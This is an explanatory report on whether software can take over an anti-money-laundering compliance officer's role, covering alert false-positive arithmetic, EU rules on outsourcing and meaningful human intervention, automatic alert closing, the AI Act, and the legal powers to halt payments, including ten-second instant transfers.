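# Human authority over AI in anti-money-laundering compliance, and whether software can hold the compliance officer's role

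## What a compliance officer does and what software already does

Anti-money laundering (AML) law requires banks, payment firms, crypto exchanges and many smaller businesses to detect, report and prevent money laundering through their services. Laundering means moving illegally obtained money through legitimate channels until its source can't be traced. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* (2023), a book chapter, quotes a United Nations estimate that launderers move 2 to 5% of the world's gross domestic product each year. A regulated firm, meaning any business bound by AML law, must put a compliance officer in charge of its day-to-day defences. Software has long done a good deal of the officer's routine work, and banks are now trying out AI agents that investigate and write.

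The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international baseline through standards that more than 200 countries and jurisdictions have committed to apply. Its Recommendation 18 calls for financial institutions to run programmes against money laundering and terrorist financing. Under an interpretive note, these programmes include internal policies and controls, screening of new employees, continuing training, and an independent audit function to test the system. Firms may scale these measures to their size and risk. The note's only sentence on the officer calls for "the appointment of a compliance officer at the management level". The note does not specify the officer's qualifications or any power to stop a payment, so national law has to do so. It also does not state that the officer must be human, which the drafters presumably took for granted.

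The New York City Bar Association, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2024), describes a compliance officer as independent of line management, the sales force and the people who bring in revenue, with the stature and authority to give an objective assessment. A junior clerk who finds that the bank's best customer is a front for a drug ring can write a memo, but a compliance officer is supposed to have the rank to act on the finding.

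### Rules, scores and agents

Banks use the word "AI" for very different software, and the differences matter for what a person can check. Traditional transaction monitoring, the checking of payments and behaviour for signs of laundering, runs on fixed rules. Somebody writes a condition, such as cash deposits above $10,000 in a day, and the system raises an alert whenever a customer meets it. Launderers respond by keeping their deposits slightly under the limit. In FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for American bank examiners, this very filter serves as the example of one that a bank may need to refine. (FFIEC is the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council; BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American AML statute.)

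A machine-learning model scores each new case using what it learned from past payments and customers whose outcomes the bank already knows, rather than a hand-written condition. An AI agent receives a goal, breaks it into steps, queries databases and other tools, and changes its approach based on the results. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) defines the term in roughly this way.

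Turksen, Benson and Adamyk (2024), in *Legal implications of automated suspicious transaction monitoring*, interviewed managers at banks and software firms in Ukraine, Estonia and Poland. They concluded that a bank without the staff and expertise for newer systems may do better with older, rule-based software, because rules give it more control and a clearer view of what the system is doing.

### One payment through a bank

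A hypothetical furniture importer has told its bank to expect about $20,000 a month from local shops. One Tuesday, $90,000 arrives from six private accounts, and within an hour the company tells the bank to send nearly all of it to a new payee abroad.

A bank's anti-money-laundering work begins with a risk assessment, in which people decide which products, customers and countries expose the bank most and how closely to watch each of them. FFIEC expects management to be able to explain the thresholds in the monitoring system, and the compliance officer or senior management should generally approve changes to it. Software supplies data and sometimes a running score. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), published by Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), describes systems at four of the territory's banks. One, a regional bank, rates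 customers from 0 to 1 and keeps adjusting the rating as their behaviour changes.

The next step is customer due diligence, which means finding out who the importer is, who owns it and what business to expect from it. Software already makes some of these decisions alone. At a large bank among the HKMA cases, an "application engine" scores business applicants using device data, earlier applications and company records, and returns pass, reject or review. A person gets involved only when the result is "review". European Union law requires meaningful human intervention in certain decisions of this kind. A digital bank in the same collection screens the photographs that applicants submit. Its team had noticed the same unknown person in the photographs of several fraudulent account holders, and in one case similar furniture or a similar passing vehicle in the background pointed to a syndicate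 behind more than 200 accounts. The importer's papers were in order, and it passed due diligence.

Software does more in monitoring than in any other step, and at large banks it has to. One global bank in Hong Kong monitors over a billion transactions a month, far more than staff could read. At smaller banks, an employee can still go through printed or on-screen reports of large cash movements and transfers by hand. A fixed rule might catch Tuesday's payment because the amount is far above the expected $20,000. A machine-learning model might give it a high score because it combines unrelated senders, a new payee and an account that empties within an hour. At the regional bank, the existing monitoring system raises alerts, a machine-learning model ranks them, and the customer score adds what the bank knows about the customer's wider dealings and connections.

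So the payment becomes an alert, and an analyst opens it. At a large bank, the analyst is rarely the compliance officer. In this first-line investigation, the analyst reads the due diligence file and the account history, searches the internet for the company and its payee, writes down a conclusion, and closes or escalates the alert. At a small bank, one employee may do several of these steps, up to completing the report. Banks are now starting to use AI agents at this stage. HKMA finds that banks use them mostly to summarise cases, sort alerts and draft narratives, and that few banks run autonomous agents inside detection. Researchers have begun to test how well AI models investigate.

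If the analyst escalates, the findings typically go to a final decision maker, an individual or a committee, who decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the state. In the United Kingdom this is the nominated officer (MLRO). An American bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" laundering, or if the transaction is out of character and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after looking at the facts. The bank does not have to prove a crime, since that is law enforcement's job. But if the importer's owner says that six relatives pooled their money to buy the owner's boat, somebody has to decide whether that explanation is good enough.

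The FFIEC calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report "an inherently subjective judgment." It tells examiners to look at the bank's process for deciding, and to leave individual decisions alone unless a failure to report is significant or shows bad faith. The filing deadline reflects the same view. A bank normally has 30 days to file, starting when it concludes after a review that the activity is suspicious. A software alert is a reason to begin that review, but it does not start the 30 days.

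Filing a report does not stop the money, and by now the $90,000 has probably left. The large Hong Kong bank tries to act sooner, with fraud controls that freeze funds in near real time and investigators who support them. Ending the customer relationship is slower, and people still make most of that decision. FFIEC wants banks to have criteria for closing an account after repeated reports, including a review by senior management and legal staff. Police can ask the bank to keep the account open, ideally in writing, but the bank decides. Risk scores also inform these decisions. At the same Hong Kong bank, a machine-learning model gave a high-risk rating to a group of customers whom the old rules had rated medium risk. The bank escalated 70% of them for investigation and later dropped 40% over financial crime concerns, though it is unclear whether that means 40% of the whole group or of those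 investigated.

### Why most alerts are false

Analysts spend most of their time on innocent customers, more because suspicious payments are rare than because the software is bad. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are suspicious, and its system flags 70% of the suspicious ones and 1% of the rest. The system flags 700 suspicious payments and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 93% of its alerts are false.

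- Suspicious payments flagged: 70% of 1,000 = 700
- Ordinary payments flagged: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
- All alerts: 700 + 9,990 = 10,690
- Share of alerts that are real: 700 ÷ 10,690 ≈ 6.5%

Ordinary payments outnumber suspicious ones by 999 to 1, so a 1% error rate on ordinary payments produces far more false alerts than real ones. Catching more suspicious payments barely changes the ratio. Even if a system flagged all 1,000 of them, with the same 1% error rate on ordinary payments, only 9.1% of its alerts would be real.

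The invented numbers are close to the rough figures the industry reports. Process Excellence Network's *How HSBC turned its biggest compliance headache into an AI success story*, a trade press article, puts the innocent share at 90 to 95% for traditional systems, and *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* cites a belief that it exceeds 98% for rule-based ones.

Machine learning can reduce false alerts. An early pilot at United Overseas Bank in Singapore cut them by 40% in transaction monitoring, and the global bank in the HKMA cases reports a 60% cut while detecting two to four times as much suspicious activity. In the worked example, a 60% cut would reduce false alerts from 9,990 to 3,996 and raise the share of alerts that are real to about 15%. This would save a lot of labour, but more than five in six of the alerts an analyst reviews would still involve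 innocent customers.

A program that closed all 10,690 alerts unread would be right in more than 93% of cases but would miss every launderer the monitoring had caught, so a high accuracy figure for closing alerts means little by itself. Also, 300 suspicious payments never became alerts, so no analyst will see them, however carefully the bank reviews its alerts. To find them, somebody has to test the system and ask whether the thresholds are right. FFIEC procedures warn against tailoring the volume of alerts solely to existing staff, though it is tempting to set thresholds by the number of analysts available.

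### How widely firms use AI in this work

The broadest recent measure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge, which surveyed 352 financial firms for its April 2026 report. Of the firms that answered the question, 24% had fully deployed AI for AML and customer checks and another 28% were piloting or developing it, for a total of 52%. The equivalent total for fraud detection was 57%. Firms took part voluntarily and reported on their own AI use, and those keen on AI were probably more likely to reply, so the true share across the industry may be lower. The 52% also includes both older scoring models and new AI agents.

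Banks appear to use AI less in investigation than in monitoring. In a survey reported by Hawk, which sells AML software, 22% of banks had AI in operation or at scale in AML transaction monitoring, and 12% had it in case management and investigations. These are a vendor's figures, so they warrant some caution, but they are consistent with the evidence from Hong Kong.

### Four parts of the role

The importer's payment called on four different things that people tend to run together when they ask whether AI can replace the compliance officer.

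The first is doing the tasks: matching names, scoring payments, collecting documents and drafting the report. Software already does much of this, and its share is growing. Judging unclear cases is harder to hand over because there may be no way to check the answer. For example, the bank may never learn whether it was right to believe the story about the boat.

Authority to halt is the power to delay, refuse or freeze a transaction, or to end a customer relationship, over commercial objections. A program has this power in a narrow technical sense whenever the bank connects it to the payment system. But whether a freeze stays in place when the head of sales wants it lifted depends on who backs it.

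A person is answerable for a decision if others can question, remove, bar, fine or prosecute them for it. The New York City Bar Association notes that American authorities may bring enforcement actions against compliance officers personally when a programme's flaws are attributable to them. A bank can switch off an AI model but cannot shift the blame to it. In Hong Kong, for example, the HKMA holds that when an AI system influences a decision, responsibility "remains firmly with senior management and Boards".

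### Deciding, supervising and signing

Firms often respond to worries about automation by promising a "human in the loop", meaning that a machine's output takes effect only after a person has decided on it, but the phrase doesn't specify what that person's daily work involves.

Someone who decides each case reads the file on the importer, can ask for more information, and can reach a different conclusion from the machine. Someone who supervises a running system does not see most cases. At the large Hong Kong bank, the application engine passes and rejects applicants by itself, while people examine the referred cases, tune the model and check its results. Such a supervisor can find the 300 missed payments, which a case-by-case reviewer cannot, but will usually learn of a wrong decision only after it has taken effect. Someone who only signs the form approves the machine's recommendation without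 examining it.

British financial firms say that people still make the decisions. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the conduct regulator, published a survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, mostly to recommend actions while humans made and carried out the decisions, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. The figures cover all of finance, and the figure for agents is based on 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

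A survey of this kind can hardly show whether a person decided a case or only signed off on the software's decision, because the person clicks the same button either way. Workload is a better clue. An analyst who approves 400 closures drafted by software in a seven-hour day has about a minute for each, which is barely enough time to open the customer's file.

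## Decisions that European Union law reserves for people

From 10 July 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) applies directly in every EU member state. Its Article 76(5) requires "meaningful human intervention" in a list of decisions about customers, which makes the difference between deciding a case and signing it off a legal matter. Other articles specify who runs a firm's AML controls and which tasks the firm must keep for itself.

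### The compliance manager and the compliance officer

Under Article 11, a regulated firm must make one member of its managing board responsible for AML compliance. This "compliance manager" ensures that the controls match the firm's risks and that the people running them have enough staff and equipment. The compliance officer runs the controls day to day, draws up the firm's overall risk assessment and is the authorities' contact point. The officer also sends suspicious activity reports to the financial intelligence unit, the state body that receives and analyses them.

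The FATF standard requires only an officer at management level, while the EU rules require one with "sufficiently high hierarchical standing" and direct access to the board. The firm must also protect the officer from retaliation and keep commercial interests from unduly influencing the officer's decisions.

A firm must also notify its management body before removing a compliance officer, then tell the supervisor about the removal and whether it was related to the officer's AML work. Suppose the head of sales wants to keep the furniture importer as a customer, the compliance officer wants to drop it, and a month later the officer loses the job. The supervisor will get the firm's explanation and can ask the officer for their own account.

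These protections are stronger than the powers that come with them. Article 11 guarantees the officer the power to "propose" measures. The authority to hold up a payment depends on other rules, chiefly Article 71, which requires the firm to refrain from carrying out transactions it suspects.

### Could a firm appoint software?

The wording of Article 11 implies that the compliance officer must be human, though the article does not state it outright. A small, low-risk company in a group may share its officer with a sister company, and the article refers to the shared officer as "an individual". An officer who has been removed may contact the supervisor on "his or her own initiative". In a simple business, the "same natural person" may serve as both manager and officer, and "natural person" is the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company.

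A determined lawyer could point out that all three phrases appear in side rules. "Individual" comes from an exception for groups, and "natural person" from a permission to combine two jobs. The main rule is only that firms "shall have a compliance officer", and the drafters could have written "natural person" there, as they did elsewhere.

That argument probably fails. EU courts read a provision together with its context and purpose, and much of the context, such as protection from retaliation, would have nothing to apply to if the compliance officer were a program. A language model could write to the supervisor about its own removal, but only if the firm that removed it left it running. Where the law requires a firm's senior managers to pass official checks, the compliance officer must pass them too, and those checks cover repute and integrity as well as knowledge.

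Software also has no legal personality, so it cannot hold an office or owe a duty to anyone. The compliance manager must, in addition, be a member of the board. Some member states let one company sit on another's board, but a named human being has to represent it.

So a firm that named software as its compliance officer would not break an express ban, but it would have no compliance officer. Article 11 mentions technology as one of the resources that the firm must give its compliance staff.

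Article 13 raises a similar problem for more junior staff. Anyone directly involved in a firm's AML work must be assessed before starting and at intervals afterwards. The assessment covers skills, knowledge and expertise, as well as good repute, honesty and integrity. Staff must declare close private or professional ties to customers and must not work on those customers' cases. The article also covers "agents and distributors", which means commercial representatives, not AI agents.

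A bank can test a program's skill by running it on old cases, perhaps more thoroughly than it could test an analyst. Honesty and repute are harder to assess, because a program has no criminal record and no past conduct outside its work. Article 13 covers only people, so a program that closes 3,000 alerts a day needs no integrity check, although a new analyst who will close 30 does. The firm's separate duty to have independent auditors or an outside expert test its controls has to make up for this. Article 13 does cover the people who supervise the program, and if their job is to catch a model's mistakes, the assessment should presumably check whether they can.

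### What a firm may not hand to a vendor

Firms may pay outsiders to do much of their AML work. They have to notify the supervisor beforehand, they remain fully liable, and they must be able to show that they understand what the provider does and why. Article 18 then lists six tasks that a firm may not outsource "under any circumstances":

- proposing and approving the firm's overall risk assessment
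- approving its internal policies, procedures and controls
- deciding on a customer's risk profile
- deciding to take on a customer or to carry out an occasional transaction, meaning one outside a continuing relationship
- reporting suspicions to the financial intelligence unit
- approving the criteria for detecting suspicious or unusual transactions.

The rule has small exceptions. For example, a firm may pass its reporting to another regulated firm in the same group and country, and some investment funds may outsource three of the six tasks if the supervisor approves.

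Buying software usually doesn't count as outsourcing. Recital 47, part of the explanatory text before the articles, excludes "the use or acquisition of third-party software" as long as the provider does not itself carry out the legal requirement. A bank that licenses a monitoring program therefore doesn't have to notify anyone under Article 18. Recitals guide interpretation and cannot override an article, but this one is consistent with the wording of Article 18, which covers tasks that service providers carry out.

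Suppose a vendor's AI agent reads customer files and returns a risk profile of low, medium or high for each customer. If the vendor runs the agent as a service and the bank's systems adopt every profile it returns, the vendor is deciding the profiles, which Article 18 forbids. Having the vendor's staff check the profiles would not make this lawful, because the bank must make the decision. If the bank instead licenses the agent, sets the criteria and decides what to do with the results, recital 47 suggests that this is not outsourcing.

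Many contracts will fall between the two. The agent may run on the vendor's servers, using a model the vendor updates and thresholds the vendor chose. The bank will call this a licence, but if nobody at the bank can explain why the line between medium and high risk is where it is, the bank will have trouble showing that it decided anything. The EU's new AML authority, AMLA, must issue guidelines on outsourcing by 10 July 2027, the day the regulation begins to apply. Firms that want their systems ready by then may have to sign contracts before the guidelines are published.

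### Automated decisions about customers

A bank that keeps the decision in-house still has to satisfy Article 76(5). It permits decisions that result from automated processes, expressly including AI, on three conditions. The system may process only data obtained under the regulation's customer due diligence chapter. The customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious activity report. And some decisions need meaningful human intervention "to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". These are decisions

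- to enter into, refuse or maintain a business relationship
- to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction
- to increase or decrease the extent of due diligence on a customer.

This requirement covers acceptances as well as rejections, since accepting a customer is also a decision to enter into a relationship. In the EU, the application engine at the large Hong Kong bank could not make either decision without a person's intervention.

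It also applies to the licensed agent that sets risk profiles, at least when a new profile changes how closely the bank checks the customer, which is normally a profile's purpose. If a bank has 1,000,000 customers and changes in their scores move 2% of them into a different due diligence tier each month, that makes 20,000 decisions a month. At ten minutes each, they would take about 3,333 hours, or a month's work for about 21 people. The bank can still update scores continuously, but it needs either those people or a rule that stops small score changes from affecting how it treats a customer.

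The data condition may also restrict automated decisions. Payment histories qualify, because due diligence under the regulation includes monitoring the customer relationship. Past suspicious activity reports and information from other banks come under different chapters, so a literal reading would exclude both from an automated decision, though both are obvious inputs to a risk score.

The list leaves out some decisions that matter a great deal to customers. Refusing a payment by an existing customer isn't on it, because "occasional" transactions are by definition those outside a business relationship. Closing an alert isn't on it either. The European Union rules on outsourcing and on automation also draw their lines in different places:

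| Decision | May an outside provider take it? | May the firm's own software take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse a new customer | No | Only with meaningful human intervention |
| Set a customer's risk profile | No | Only with meaningful human intervention, if due diligence changes |
| End a customer relationship | Not among the six prohibited tasks | Only with meaningful human intervention |
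| Refuse an existing customer's payment | Not among the six prohibited tasks | Not on the list in Article 76(5) |
| Close an alert | Not among the six prohibited tasks | Not on the list in Article 76(5) |
| Report a suspicion | No, with a group exception | The compliance officer must send it |

Banks that share information in partnerships may pass on AI-generated information only if the process that generated it was subject to "adequate human oversight". The regulation defines neither this phrase nor "meaningful human intervention".

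The right to an explanation is in tension with Article 73, which forbids firms to tell customers that they have reported them or are assessing them for a report. A bank that turns the importer away because the importer's ownership papers contradict each other can say so, but if it has also reported the importer, it must explain the refusal without hinting at the report. The EU's Court of Justice set a fairly high standard for explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a data protection case in which a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. A company must do more than hand over a formula; it must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how.

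### Alerts that close themselves

In the third and most ordinary arrangement, a bank's own program closes alerts that it rates as low risk, and no analyst opens them. Article 18 doesn't apply, since no outsider is involved, and Article 76(5) doesn't list the decision. The regulation therefore permits it, on some conditions. The bank must assess transactions against any relevant fact it knows. It must also keep a record of each assessment, including the circumstances it considered, even when it files no report. If closing an alert lowers the customer's rating, and with it the level of due diligence, Article 76(5) does apply.

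AMLA proposed further limits in its draft monitoring guidelines of 3 June 2026. According to the law firm CMS, in *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026), firms could close alerts automatically only where automated analysis shows no sign of suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk indicator. *Deep Dive into Ongoing Monitoring Under AMLR* (2026), a commentary by the compliance software vendor Vestlane, reads the draft as ruling out automatic clearing for higher-risk customers. It also reads the draft as requiring firms to assess and document whether a bought tool's default settings suit them, and as warning that a backlog of unexamined alerts is itself a failure. That warning gives a bank short of analysts another reason to let software close more alerts.

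The test for automatic closing is somewhat circular, because the program's own analysis determines which alerts it may close. If it misclassifies the importer's six payments as a family loan, it will find nothing suspicious and close the alert, in full compliance with the draft. People can find such errors only by reopening some of the closed cases, since a review of open alerts would miss them. If 1% of the automatic closures are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong closure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The reviewer would still have to recognise the error, but even a small bank could afford to review a sample of this size.

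Industry replies mostly addressed other parts of the draft. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), written for members such as PayPal, Revolut and Wise, did not challenge the limits on automatic closing. The association's main worry about technology was that AI might become compulsory. It asked AMLA to distinguish a duty to consider advanced tools from a duty to use them, since rules or manual controls may work well enough at a small firm. Accountancy Europe, which represents accountants, also opposed any expectation that businesses adopt costly automated monitoring where it doesn't suit them.

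The draft expects firms to obtain "sufficient information" from vendors to oversee, challenge and explain a bought tool, but many tools rest on proprietary models. The Electronic Money Association also wants firms to be able to meet this standard without access to source code or training data, provided they understand the tool's role, assumptions and limits, can assess its suitability and performance, and can challenge its results. That seems reasonable. A reviewer deciding on the importer has little use for source code but would gain a lot from knowing how often the tool is wrong about this type of customer, which a proper assessment of performance should show.

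The Dutch foundation Privacy First (2026) wants AMLA to prohibit automated risk profiling. It cites Dutch findings of discrimination by banks and a 2026 Amnesty International report that calls for a ban on such systems. AMLA could hardly impose such a ban, since Article 76(5) expressly permits automated decisions and guidelines cannot overrule a regulation. Privacy First makes a similar point elsewhere in its reply when it complains that AMLA is inventing rules it has no power to make.

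Privacy First's criticism of the safeguards is harder to dismiss. It found no mention in the draft that human intervention must be meaningful, and it warned of people blindly believing what the computer produces. The Dutch banking association NVB states that analysts currently decide to file suspicious activity reports "with meaningful human intervention". This statement covers decisions to file but leaves open who decides, in the far more numerous other cases, that there is nothing to report.

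AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* closed on 3 September 2026. The final guidelines, which CMS expected in the fourth quarter of 2026, may set different limits on automatic closing.

### What makes human intervention meaningful

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by a law that provides safeguards. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a firm can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

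The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused a woman credit, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and the general method but kept the weights secret, and it argued that it only supplied information while lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the referring court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges reasoned that if they accepted SCHUFA's argument, people would have a gap in their legal protection, because the agency would not count as making a decision and the lender could not explain the score.

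The same reasoning applies to an AML vendor whose risk score nearly always determines whether a bank accepts a customer. The score can still be the decision even if a bank employee records the outcome. *SCHUFA* thus shifts attention from whether a person took part to how much the outcome depended on the software. A bank could measure this by counting how often its reviewers depart from the recommendation, but a low rate may also mean that the model is very good and leaves them little to correct.

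British law now uses nearly the same words as EU law, but with a different effect. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, has long advised that reviewers should weigh a recommendation, look at other evidence and have the power to reject the recommendation. But the Act lets firms make most significant decisions by software alone if customers can ask for a human review afterwards, with tighter rules for sensitive data such as health records. A British bank may therefore use software to refuse an account and assign a person only if the applicant objects, whereas Article 76(5) requires human intervention at an EU bank whether or not anybody objects.

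Whether a person must look at every case remains unsettled. The regulation's wording favours this reading, because it subjects "any decision" of the listed kinds to human intervention that ensures "such a decision" is accurate and appropriate. Banks that open accounts within minutes will prefer a looser reading, under which people set the rules, check samples and handle complaints. Recital 150 gives them a decent argument. It provides that firms should be able to use automated decision-making as set out in Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns decisions made without human involvement. Requiring a person to decide every case would leave little of that permission.

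The stricter reading is still the better one for refusals and account closures. Checking a sample of decisions can show that a system is usually right, but it doesn't help an applicant who was wrongly refused and whose case wasn't in the sample. The benefit of human review is less clear when the system accepts a customer whose papers are all in order, and supervisors may well tolerate lighter checks there. On any reading, a review falls short of the 2018 guidelines if the reviewer sees only "reject, 0.91" and has a minute to confirm it, because nobody can consider all the relevant data in that time. How well people review decisions when they have enough time is a separate, experimental question.

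### AML software under the AI Act

Contrary to a common claim, most AML software is not "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and so does not need human oversight on that ground. The Act's Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. The entry closest to banking covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

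AML monitoring software arguably falls outside the annex's entry on creditworthiness because it checks whether payments look like laundering, not whether someone can repay a loan. This is a stronger argument than the one people often make from the entry's exception for fraud detection, which doesn't clearly cover money laundering because the two are different offences. The annex has no entry for deciding who may open a bank account. Its section on law enforcement covers systems used by or for the authorities, and a recital excludes financial intelligence units' administrative analysis under AML law from that section.

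Part of the confusion may come from a sentence in Article 6, under which a system that profiles people is always high-risk. This rule applies only to systems already listed in Annex III, and it stops their providers from arguing that the risk is too small to matter.

A few AML tools come close to the uses that the Act lists in Annex III or bans. Software that checks whether an applicant's selfie matches the passport is exempt because it only confirms that people are who they say they are. A system that searches thousands of applicants' photographs for the same unknown face, as the digital bank in Hong Kong might want after its discovery, looks more like biometric identification, which Annex III lists. The Act also bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. This ban should not cover a score built on actual payments, but it might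 cover one built mainly on nationality, age and address.

The amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It also postponed the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products under EU safety law from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 76(5) will therefore apply to banks almost five months before the high-risk rules apply to anyone under Annex III. A bank that uses one score both to grant loans and to rate customers for laundering risk will have to comply with both Article 76(5) and the high-risk rules, because the fraud exception won't cover lending.

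## Authority to halt a payment, and payments that settle in ten seconds

A compliance officer who can only "propose" measures cannot stop a payment. In both the United Kingdom and the EU, the power to stop one comes mainly from a rule that prohibits a bank from carrying out a payment it suspects until it has reported the suspicion and, usually, waited for an answer. These rules depend on somebody having time to become suspicious, but an instant transfer in euros must reach the payee within ten seconds.

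### The British nominated officer

British law makes it a crime to handle criminal property or help someone else handle it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, according to *Extending the SAR moratorium period*, a legal commentary from i-law. A bank that sends on money it suspects is criminal property risks committing this offence, but it has a defence if it reports its suspicion first and obtains consent. Banks therefore call a request for consent a "defence against money laundering".

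Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, a bank employee suspicious of the furniture importer can report to the nominated officer and ask for consent to make the payment. The officer may consent only after reporting to the National Crime Agency, and only if the agency agrees, if seven working days pass without a refusal, or if the agency refuses and a further 31 days pass.

If the officer reports on a Tuesday, the seven working days run from that Wednesday to the Thursday of the following week. If the agency hasn't replied by then, the officer may release the payment. If it refuses on that Thursday, the bank has to hold the money until the 39th day after the report, and courts can extend that by up to 186 days.

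An officer who consents to a payment too early, while knowing or suspecting that the money is criminal, faces up to five years in prison. Failing to report a suspicion carries the same maximum, as Menz (2024) notes in *The Role of the Money Laundering Reporting Officer*, a guide for people who hold the job. These penalties give the officer authority that rank alone wouldn't. The head of sales may be more senior but cannot lawfully order the payment through, and the officer has a strong personal reason to refuse.

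Software could count the days and hold the money, but it could not take the officer's place in this scheme, because the offence depends on what a person knew or suspected and is punishable by prison.

### Delaying a payment to protect the customer

The consent procedure is poorly suited to cases where a fraudster has talked a customer into sending money. The industry body UK Finance counted over 230,000 of these scams in 2023, with losses of £459.7 million. About 98% of this fraud went through Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer system, according to a government memorandum reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation. Banks had to complete payments by a fixed deadline, which left them little time to talk to the victim.

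HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) extended the time a bank may hold a domestic sterling payment to the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. By the end of the first business day after receipt, the bank must have established reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It may use the extra time only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to make the payment. It must tell the payer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless that would be unlawful, and must cover any interest and charges the delay causes.

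This rule would not cover the importer's payment, both because the money is going abroad and because the bank suspects its own customer. The bank would have to use the consent procedure instead.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says that reasonable grounds need an objective factual basis, beyond "mere speculation". An unusual payment is only a reason to ask questions, since many customers have good reasons for erratic account activity. Much monitoring software works by flagging unusual payments, so a high anomaly score alone probably doesn't justify a four-day delay, though it might if other victims have also reported the payee's account.

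The guidance also allows the receiving bank to withhold an incoming payment from the customer if paying it out would break AML law, or if reasons outside the bank's control mean the nominated officer cannot yet determine whether it would. A backlog caused by too few analysts would be unlikely to count as such a reason.

### Three working days in the European Union

Article 71 of the European Union's AML regulation works similarly but with a shorter wait. A firm that knows or suspects that a transaction involves criminal proceeds must refrain from it until it has filed a suspicious activity report and followed any instructions from the financial intelligence unit. If no contrary instruction arrives within three working days, the firm may go ahead after assessing the risks. The British act gives this power to a named officer, whereas Article 71 binds the firm, whose internal rules have to settle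 who can stop the payment.

A directive that the European Union adopted alongside the regulation in 2024 gives the financial intelligence unit its own power to suspend a transaction. The unit can also suspend the use of a whole account for up to five working days, according to Better Regulation's *Article 24 Suspension or withholding of consent* (2024). Countries may allow longer suspensions if they provide safeguards, such as a right to challenge the suspension in court. The Netherlands introduced a related power on 10 November 2025. Its unit can ask a bank to suspend a transaction for five working days and can extend the suspension by another five, according to Projective Group's commentary on the Dutch AML act, *New in the Wwft the FIU request to suspend transactions*.

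Under an exception in Article 71, a firm may carry out a transaction if it cannot refrain from doing so, or if refraining would spoil an attempt to pursue the people behind it. The firm must inform the financial intelligence unit immediately afterwards. Instant payments make the scope of this exception important.

### Inside the ten seconds

The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2024/886*) requires banks that offer ordinary euro transfers to offer instant ones too, at any hour and for no higher charge. Banks in the euro area have had to receive instant transfers since 9 January 2025 and send them since 9 October 2025. Euro-area payment and e-money firms have until 9 April 2027 to do both.

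Suppose the importer banks in the euro area and sends its money on as an instant transfer.

1. Before the clock starts, the importer enters the payee's name and account number. Its bank checks with the payee's bank that they match and warns the importer if they don't. The importer may ignore the warning.
2. The importer authorises the payment, and the ten seconds begin when its bank receives the order, even at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.
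3. The bank checks that the conditions for payment are met and that the account holds enough money. It reserves or debits the amount and immediately sends the payment to the payee's bank.
4. The payee's bank makes the money available to the payee and confirms this to the importer's bank. It must do both before the ten seconds are up.
5. If no confirmation arrives in time, the importer's bank must immediately restore the account to its earlier state. Either way, it tells the importer whether the money reached the payee.

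Both banks' checks, and the messages between the banks, have to fit into this time. A person reading at 250 words a minute reads about 40 words in ten seconds. An analyst already watching the screen might manage to press a button, but could not open the importer's file, look up the payee or telephone anyone. The EU's legislators accepted this for sanctions checks, writing in recital 25 that it is "impossible" for banks to verify flagged instant payments in time and that banks therefore reject them.

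The procedure also provides no way to hold a payment. A British bank can keep a suspicious payment pending while someone calls the customer, but an instant euro payment either arrives or fails. A customer whose payment fails can resubmit it as an ordinary transfer, which has a later deadline and leaves time for a person to review it.

### What people can decide before and after

A person can still decide in advance which payments the software should stop, but must do so without seeing the individual payments. The compliance officer might approve a rule that rejects any instant transfer above €50,000 if most of the money arrived within the past two hours from senders new to the account. That rule would reject the importer's transfer, but also one from a family that has pooled its savings for a house and is paying the seller on the same day.

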